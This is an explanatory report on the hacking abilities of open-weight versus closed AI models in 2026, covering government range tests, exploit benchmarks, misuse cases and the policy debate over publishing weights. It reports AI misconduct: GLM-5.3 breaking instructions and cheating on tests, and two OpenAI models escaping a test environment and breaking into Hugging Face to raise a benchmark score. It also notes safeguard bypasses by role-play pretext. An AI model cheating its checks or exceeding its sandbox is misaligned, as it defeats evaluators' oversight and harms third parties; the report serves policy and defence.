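The open models were cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run of 100 million tokens on a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. The V4 Pro figure, about one cent per million tokens, is possible only if nearly all the tokens were cached text that the model reread. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so its actual costs may have differed.

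Comparing costs per run favours a cheap model even if it achieves little, so AISI also compared costs on the narrow tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. On these, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task, while Opus 4.5, a closed model with similar skill at narrow tasks, cost $12.50, or about 45 times as much. But V4 Pro did not get as far as Opus 4.5 on the range.

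### Kimi K3 and complete exploits

Later that month, AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 for the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets towards a working exploit for each of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The exact scores in the first row come from Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

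| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws turned into full control of the target | — | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Completed runs of The Last Ones | — | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench without producing a complete exploit, because the benchmark gives credit for intermediate milestones, such as making the program crash. The US models' score was a little over twice as high, but they produced 20 complete exploits on average. The number of complete exploits is more useful than the score for judging what an attacker could do with the model alone.

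How K3 compares with closed models on the range depends on whether the measure is first success or reliability. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, and K3 did so about three months later. By May, however, a newer version of Mythos Preview was completing it in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. K3 was still far less reliable than the closed models of May.

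K3 was weaker at hacking than its general scores would suggest. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained K3 mostly on Claude's answers about general knowledge, programming and agent work. A US government science adviser had accused Moonshot of copying from Anthropic's models in this way, which is called distillation. The test results can't confirm the accusation, because K3 would show the same weakness if Moonshot had given it little practice at security tasks. Further training can evidently remove much of the weakness, since K3.1 Pro did far better on Moonshot's own exploit test.

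### GLM-5.3 and Epoch AI's cyber index

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was much better at developing exploits. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for the model as 54.4%, more than twice what AISI and CAISI had measured for GLM-5.2. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found in October that the ability had more than doubled, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, as Mythos Preview had done five months earlier.

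Z.ai also reported a score of 84.5% on CyberGym, the test of finding software flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A single run over 1,507 tasks has a margin of error of nearly two percentage points, so this lead could easily be due to chance.

Longer attacks were harder for GLM-5.3. It completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was Irregular's best result for an open model, though still behind the leading closed ones. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in separate tests, the model broke instructions and cheated to get some of its correct answers. Scoring based only on the final answer would count those answers as successes.

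Epoch AI's cyber version of its capabilities index combines results from several security benchmarks. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) placed GLM-5.3 first among open models, at the level the closed frontier had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That gap is at the upper end of AISI's July estimate. The two figures come from different tests and different open models, so they are not evidence that the gap grew between July and October. Barry published the estimate a week before Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro.

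### Firefox fixes turned into exploits

Benchmarks usually supply the flaw that a model has to exploit. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 a more realistic task in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. Mozilla publishes security fixes in Firefox's source code before it releases the version that contains them. During this period, known as the patch gap, a published fix can reveal a flaw that users' browsers still have.

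KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) describes a test in which GLM-5.3 received a version of Firefox, a few simple tools and the information that was public on that version's release day. The researchers told it to look for fixes that had not yet shipped and gave it no further help. The model had to produce a web page that would read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking on anything.

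GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions of Firefox that were current between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing. Attempts were limited to 48 hours, and the fastest took 12. No provider's safeguards blocked the work, which the researchers had presented to the model as a security exercise.

The $1,000 figure excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on all the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and experiments to build a realistic offline environment. An attacker starting from nothing would probably pay much more than $1,000 for the first exploit, but each later one would be cheap.

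The six successes are also not independent evidence. All the attacks on the most recent versions combined a weakness from the patch gap with the same unpublished flaw, which got them past Firefox's other protections. Ament and colleagues reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. GLM-5.3 might have found a replacement, but its record against those versions doesn't show that it would have.

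Similar attacks on Chrome failed, although the researchers spent about $100,000 on them too. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. Firefox and Chrome both release updates weekly, but GLM-5.3 needed only 12 to 48 hours. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping security fixes private until they are ready to ship. They do not say whether open models help attackers or defenders more overall.

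### Kimi K3.1 Pro and a moving frontier

Once several models could complete The Last Ones, AISI built harder ranges. Doing Life is a small company network that follows basic security guidance, with antivirus software on every machine. The agent starts inside the network and must complete 23 steps. In Doing Life Advanced, the agent starts outside the network with no login details, the machines have current security updates, and user accounts have fewer rights. Zero Energy, the hardest range, has stronger protection and no planted attack route, and a security review had found no way in.

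AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* on 8 December 2026. The table takes AISI's results from Faisal's description in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (2026) and the run counts for OpenAI's models from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Completed runs | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
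|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 | — | — |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | none | — | — |
| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 11 of 11 | 12 of 12 |

K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Mythos 5 on all three ranges, and average progress was also similar. On Doing Life, K3.1 Pro reached step 20 on average and Mythos 5 reached step 19. K3.1 Pro went on sale about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights were released nearly five months after Mythos 5, so the lag was still within AISI's July estimate. An open model had now matched the jump that closed models made in the spring, even though Moonshot had removed security material from the extra training.

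AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but tested K3.1 Pro as released, through a hosted service. K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks. The test is therefore a fair comparison of the models' abilities but not of what attackers can use, because Anthropic restricts access to Mythos and blocks dangerous requests (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

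The frontier had moved again by the time K3.1 Pro caught up with Mythos 5. A week earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) had reported that both Astra models broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, finding routes the designers had not built in. The table lists only 11 runs for GPT-6 Astra because an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth.

The Astra models also ran without their safeguards, and nobody defended the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The error probably doesn't fully explain the result, because OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt in the same evaluation. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

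Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to match today's frontier closed models in 2027. The measured lag of four to seven months suggests a similar date. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026, so open models would reach its level between January and April 2027. This assumes that the lag stays the same, but a stronger safeguard, a withheld release or a sudden advance on either side could change it.

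### What ten runs can show

K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten runs on Doing Life, and Mythos 5 in two of ten. The 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates are about 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5, so either model could be considerably better than the other. Their similar average progress makes a very large difference less likely, but AISI acknowledges that it can't rule out a modest one.

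The results on Zero Energy are much clearer. A model with a true success rate of 78% would complete all twelve runs only about 5% of the time (0.78¹² ≈ 0.05), so a model that did so probably has a higher rate. By the same calculation, a model that failed all twelve probably has a success rate below 22%. Twelve runs are enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds more often than K3.1 Pro, though not that K3.1 Pro could never succeed.

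AISI found that each successful run with K3.1 Pro cost about $42, which leaves out the failed runs. If those cost the same, an attacker with a 30% chance of success would spend an average of 42 / 0.3 = $140 per completed attack on Doing Life, and at a 10% chance $420 on Doing Life Advanced. The real figures could be higher, because a failing agent may use its full budget of 200 million tokens. These sums are still small for a criminal group, so cost would do little to deter an attack. The risk of detection might deter one, but the ranges don't measure that risk.

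The tests may also understate what open models can do. AISI said in July that it had not tuned its set-up for them, and that this probably lowered their scores slightly. An attacker could try different harnesses or train the weights further on security tasks, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Larger token budgets might also help, since the success rates of the closed models tested in May were still rising at the 100-million-token limit. Closed models might also gain from more tuning and larger budgets, so the measured lag is uncertain.

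### Why an agent stalls

On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell from the step record whether GLM-5.2 lacked the security skill for the next step or could no longer sustain a long plan. The results on narrow tasks suggest that planning was the problem, because GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on them at all four levels of difficulty. But the next step may have needed a skill that the 70 narrow tasks hardly cover.

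Two further experiments could help distinguish between these explanations. AISI could test the difficult step as a separate task, giving the agent a fresh context and all the information it needs. If GLM-5.2 solved it, the problem in the full run was probably planning or memory. AISI could also start the agent just after the difficult step. If it continued easily, it would have been missing one skill, but if it soon stalled again, it would have a more general weakness.

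Whether a model stalls because of weak planning or missing skill affects how much protection the stall provides. A person directing the attack, or a harness that keeps better notes, could make up for weak planning without any change to the model. Missing skill is harder to replace, because the attacker would have to supply it or train the model. K3.1 Pro also seems to fail late. If its three completed runs on Doing Life each count as 23 steps and all ten runs averaged 20, the seven failed runs averaged almost 19. A modest improvement near the end could therefore turn many of these failures into completed attacks.

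## Misuse cases and the arguments about releasing weights

A completed attack on a simulated network shows that a model can carry one out, but not that criminals have used it to do so. Attackers used open models in several recorded cases from 2025 and 2026. Only one of these intrusions is a clear case of downloadable weights giving attackers something a closed service would not, and Google describes that case as suspected. Researchers used closed models to find the best-known flaws of October 2026. But the record is a poor guide to how common misuse of open models is, because nobody logs what happens on a private machine.

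### Who used open models, and how investigators know

The earliest case dates from June 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTSTEAL, malware that the Russian state-backed group APT28 used against Ukraine. The malware prompts a copy of Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on Hugging Face for one-line Windows commands. It runs whatever commands the model returns, then sends system information and documents to the attackers. The evidence that the malware uses this model is strong because its code contains the model's name and the prompts.

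Open weights probably made little difference to APT28. A programmer needs only minutes to write commands that copy office files, and PROMPTFLUX, another malware family that Google found, used the closed model Gemini to rewrite its own code. APT28 also sent its requests through an outside company, probably using stolen access tokens, instead of running the model itself.

*Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a second case, a hacking campaign that the security team Unit 42 attributed to a Chinese-speaking individual in Zhuhai. Unit 42 drew on the person's GitHub activity and a record of an agent session from May 2026. The agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model, searched for known software flaws and ranked them as targets. It tried three times to break in by itself and failed each time because the targets required a login. Working by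 hand, the attacker took data through one flaw and ran commands through another, but never fully compromised a target. The model helped more with research than with breaking in. It is unclear whether the attacker ran the weights privately or bought access from DeepSeek.

Some reports cover many attacks but give weaker evidence about which model was used. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) cites the Taiwanese firm TeamT5, which found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI. TeamT5 couldn't always identify the model. A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from the effects of more staff or new orders.

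The case in which open weights mattered most involves UNC6508, an espionage group that Google links to China. *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Google suspects the group of installing an open-weight model inside cloud systems it had broken into. The victims would then have supplied the computing power, and no AI company would have seen the prompts. An attacker can't do this with a closed model without first stealing its weights. The published accounts don't name the model or describe what it produced, so it isn't known whether the model made the attack more effective.

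Evidence on fraud is thinner. In 2025, Google Threat Intelligence Group found that almost every notable AI tool on underground forums advertised help with phishing, but the advertisements do not establish which models the tools run on. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, predicts that criminals will fine-tune open models to run long romance and investment scams with little supervision. The clearest evidence on abusive content concerns image generators rather than language models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, reported in 2023 that offenders were making child sexual abuse images with downloaded image models.

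Investigators can also misjudge malware samples. According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, the ransomware PromptLock, which generates its code with a language model, was a prototype by university researchers. The security firm ESET at first took it for an active threat.

### Why closed models dominate the record

The most detailed accounts of misuse come from companies that run closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations. The operation's agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt any that was detected until it no longer was. Because the attackers used Claude, Anthropic could describe this workflow, disrupt the activity and share what it had learned. Nobody can do the same for a model on an attacker's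 own server unless investigators seize the server or the attacker leaves it exposed.

Counting public cases therefore understates the share of misuse that involves open models. Suppose 100 attackers use closed models and 100 use private copies of open ones. If providers catch 30% of the first group and investigators identify the model in 3% of the second, the public record contains 30 cases involving closed models and three involving open ones, even though the two groups are the same size.

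Investigators often can't identify the model used. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* reported that a criminal group had an exploit for a previously unknown flaw, which would have let it bypass two-factor authentication. Google had high confidence that AI had helped, because the code had textbook formatting, long explanatory comments and an invented severity score. Google believed the model was not Gemini, but these features would fit many other models, open or closed.

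However, the bias does not mean most attackers have moved to open models. The same review found criminals using automated registration and resale services to get anonymous access to premium closed models, which they would have had little reason to do if free models had served them equally well that spring.

### The October 2026 disclosures

The wave of security incidents that some commentators called "Black October" began with PHP2Shell, a pair of critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web. The flaws let an attacker run code on a server remotely, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) gives their severity as 9.2 out of 10. Le Fil IA's *[AINews] Octobre noir* (2026) lists further incidents from the same 48 hours, including a maximum-severity flaw, dating from 2014, in the code-hosting software GitLab.

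The models known to have found PHP2Shell were closed. *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026) reports that two security teams, Calif and Wiz, discovered the flaws independently using GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon. The models produced a working attack from the flaws, one of which a human audit had found in 2024. The PHP Foundation had set that one aside because nobody could work out how to exploit it.

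Human mistakes then made matters worse. Someone who apparently didn't know the flaws were still secret posted about them on a public forum. The PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for leaking a video of the exploit and the company Chainguard for publishing fixes six hours early. Attackers were already using the flaws when the official fix came out on 21 October. Corvin (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that China-linked hackers hit targets in four countries and compromised 24 firewalls.

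Open models may have played a part in these events. GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into exploits, so attackers could have used it on PHP in the same way, but no public evidence identifies the models they used. A Chinese attacker would not necessarily have used a Chinese model. Le Fil IA also mentions a China-aligned group that used ARTEX, an open-source framework for automated attacks, against more than 2,250 Microsoft 365 customers, but the model running in ARTEX may not have been open.

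Researchers could test whether the wave depended on closed models by giving GLM-5.3 the PHP code from before the fix. Z.ai published the weights in August, so the model's training data can't include the October disclosures. If the model succeeded without web access, that would show that an open model could have found or exploited the flaws at the time.

### Lambert's reconsideration

Lambert had long argued that critics exaggerated the danger of open models. In Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, his April response to Mythos Preview, he already conceded that cybersecurity was a more serious case than earlier scares. According to 4o4-ai's summary of the same title, he objected that downloading weights does not give an attacker the computing power and tools to use them well.

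A few weeks before the October wave, he went further and argued that GLM-5.3 had reached the level of Mythos, that its weights had been public for over a month, and that little had visibly changed. He concluded that an accidental release of Mythos in April would have been more or less "fine", causing more incidents but no sudden change in the kind of risk.

On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by this but was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software, and he gave more credit to safety researchers who had predicted a period of instability. He still distinguished between technology companies having to work harder and public infrastructure failing. He also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit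 harms nobody until the attacker gets people to visit a web page.

His argument has two weak points. GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models in the longer attacks that AsiaOne described, so a quiet month with GLM-5.3 available is only partial evidence of what would happen if Mythos were open. A month is also a short time for detecting attacks, since UNC6508 stayed in some networks for more than a year before anyone noticed.

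The missing logs only partly weaken his argument. Without them we often can't tell which model an attacker used, but we would still notice a widespread failure of hospitals or power grids. The absence of such a disaster is evidence against the most alarming predictions. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test of those predictions, because it matched Mythos 5 on AISI's ranges and its weights have been public since early November.

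### The case for restricting releases

Supporters of restriction point first to dangerous capabilities. Open agents can now take over small simulated networks and write browser exploits, which earlier open models could not do. Critics reply that these tests leave out human defenders, and that an ordinary login screen stopped the agent in the Unit 42 case. This reply is weaker now than it was in the spring, because the attacker's session took place in May, before GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were released.

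AISI notes that people with a model's weights can often easily reverse its refusal training, which strengthens the case for restricting release. Safeguards on closed models can fail too. Attackers got help from Gemini by pretending to take part in a hacking contest, and one criminal described by Anthropic used a stolen access key for about three weeks. But a closed model's provider can then cancel the key and strengthen the filter for everyone, which isn't possible for copies of a model that people run themselves.

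A developer cannot recall a model after publishing its weights, so it cannot undo the release if it underestimated the danger. Supporters of release answer that the danger fades over time, because the weights become less useful to attackers as defenders fix the flaws that the model can find. This argument works for browsers that update weekly, but much less well for hospital equipment or routers that nobody updates for years.

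The fourth premise is that nobody can monitor private use. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese attacks harder to detect and punish. But an attack still has to reach its victim and can leave traces there. Ticong recommends that organisations investigate unexplained use of graphics processors and new cloud servers, which could expose a group like UNC6508. These checks can reveal an intrusion under way, whereas a provider may notice an attacker earlier, during preparation.

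Finally, open models catch up with closed ones before defenders can fix their systems. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI would sharply accelerate attacks within months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The best reply is that restricting weights may not give defenders more time. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, takes the agencies to believe that governments can no longer keep these abilities from malicious users. If one country stops its developers from publishing weights, attackers can download a model from another. Saxe therefore wants policy to move beyond denying attackers access.

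### The case for publishing weights

The most direct benefit of releasing weights is private hosting, which lets a hospital or law firm run a model without sending its records to the developer. The same privacy hides criminal use, and no technical rule can restrict that privacy to honest users. Another benefit, according to AISI, is that a downloaded model stays the same until its owner changes it, though any flaws in its safety training also remain.

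Safety researchers need weights for experiments that a closed service does not allow, such as examining a model's internal computations. AISI uses open models for some of its research. Laboratories could instead give vetted researchers access to closed weights, but the laboratories would then choose who can study their products.

Open models also help defenders. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while looking for information that would improve their score on a security benchmark. Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI model contains hack after OpenAI models go rogue*, reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to contain the attack. *When guardrails go wrong* calls this a clear example of open models making defence easier. But one incident can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. A closed provider could also offer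 vetted defenders a version with fewer refusals.

Supporters also argue that open release keeps a few companies and governments from controlling access to AI. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* describes how the White House placed Claude Fable and Mythos under export controls on 12 June 2026, after Amazon reported a way around Fable's safeguards. The order covered all foreign nationals, and Anthropic withdrew both products because complying any other way was too complicated. No government could have cut off access this way to a model that people had already downloaded. But open weights spread power less widely than one might expect from the number of downloads, because few people own machines that can run Kimi K3.1 Pro, and only a handful of companies can train a model like it.

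The last argument concerns marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools and models allow. If attackers can do the same things with an existing open model, another release adds little risk. Sceptics make a similar point about closed models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites their observation that OpenAI released GPT-5.5 even though it equalled Mythos Preview on several security benchmarks.

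The result depends on the baseline. GPT-5.5 came with monitoring, so it is a poor baseline for a model without any. Small increases in attackers' effectiveness also add up. If each of ten releases makes attackers 10% more effective than the one before, together they make attackers about 2.6 times as effective (1.1¹⁰). A regulator that compares each model only with its predecessor would see each release as harmless and approve all ten. If it instead compared each model with those available on a fixed date, it would see the total increase, but it would also hold the tenth developer responsible for what the other nine had done.

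### Preparation time

Defenders have time to prepare between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, and Moonshot published the weights of a matching model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, 149 days later on 5 November.

Not every defender could use all 149 days. A defender finishes with L − a − r days to spare, where L is the lag in days, a is the delay before the defender gets access to the closed model, and r is the time needed to find and install repairs. A company that gained access on 1 September, 84 days after the release, and needed 90 days for repairs would have finished 25 days after the weights came out (149 − 84 − 90 = −25). Anthropic restricted Mythos to vetted partners, and the export order of 12 June came three days after the release, so many defenders probably had far fewer than 149 days.

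Defenders also did not know in advance when the period would end. AISI published its comparison of the two models on 8 December, 33 days after the weights were released. Defenders can plan only around the usual lag of four to seven months.

Developers can shorten the lag by distilling stronger models or by improving an existing model instead of building a new one. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai produced GLM-5.3 entirely by fine-tuning GLM-5.2. The lag grows when closed laboratories make a sudden advance or open developers decide to wait. Giving defenders earlier access does not change the lag, but it lets them use more of that time.

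### Measures before and after release

Developers already use several measures to make open release safer.

| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before publication | OpenAI's attack on its own gpt-oss | The developer judges its own product |
| Delayed release | Z.ai's two-week delay for GLM-5.3 | Adds little time |
| Data filtering | Moonshot's removal of security material from K3.1 Pro's further training | Much hacking skill remained |
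| Licence conditions | Z.ai's security review for very large companies that sell model access | Criminals ignore licences |
| Checks by hosts | Monitoring prompts and closing accounts | Do not cover private copies |

*A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that Z.ai announced on 14 August that it was delaying GLM-5.3's release because the model was good enough at exploiting flaws to need more testing and stronger controls first. The two-week delay adds roughly 7% to 12% to a lag of four to seven months. It is more useful for testing than for extending the lag, provided that a bad result can still stop the release.

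Independent tests need more time than Moonshot allowed. It sold access to K3.1 Pro for 13 days before publishing the weights. Waiting for AISI's results would have extended this to 46 days. Customers could have used the model in the meantime through Moonshot's service, where the company could monitor them. The delay would mainly have hurt people who needed a private copy.

Licences have the least effect on crime. SecureWorld's *Alert* notes that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT licence. The review clause Z.ai added for GLM-5.3 binds only very large companies, which are not the likely attackers. The clause could still improve security indirectly if large hosts have to monitor their customers to pass the review.

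Checks by hosts can reach many users because most people rent the largest models. A host that serves the model can see the prompts, but a company that rents out only the processors normally can't. Attackers can also steal computing power instead of renting it, as UNC6508 allegedly did. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety but that several together could meaningfully reduce the risk.

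### The law in the EU, the United States and China

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights and basic information about the model, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licences whose restrictions depend on the number of users, so Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 would probably not qualify. The MIT licence of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash would.

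The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate for training is six operations per active parameter per token. With 104 billion active parameters, Kimi K3.1 Pro's architecture crosses the threshold after about 16 trillion tokens:

10²⁵ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹³

Moonshot trained the much smaller Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens, so K3.1 Pro is very likely above the EU AI Act's compute threshold for models with systemic risk. Developers of models above the threshold must test them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, whatever the licence. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who breach these duties and order them to withdraw models from the EU market. Such an order can stop official distribution but can't delete copies people already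 have.

The United States has no general ban on publishing weights, and Amazon released the weights of Ergo in December 2026. The June order against Anthropic controlled access to closed models. Export rules are poorly suited to open models because they generally don't cover published technology and software. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with no exemption for open weights. In Washington, the debate has centred on Chinese models. *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes the concerns as national security, intellectual property and technological competition. A ban could keep American companies from using Kimi or GLM, but foreign attackers would still have the weights.

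China regulates AI services offered to the public more closely than the release of weights. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer these services in mainland China to control content and, in many cases, to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't apply to developers that offer no service to the public there. They therefore cover a chatbot that Moonshot runs in Beijing much more clearly than weights that someone downloads in Berlin. Z.ai presented its delay of GLM-5.3 as its own security decision, not as a legal requirement.
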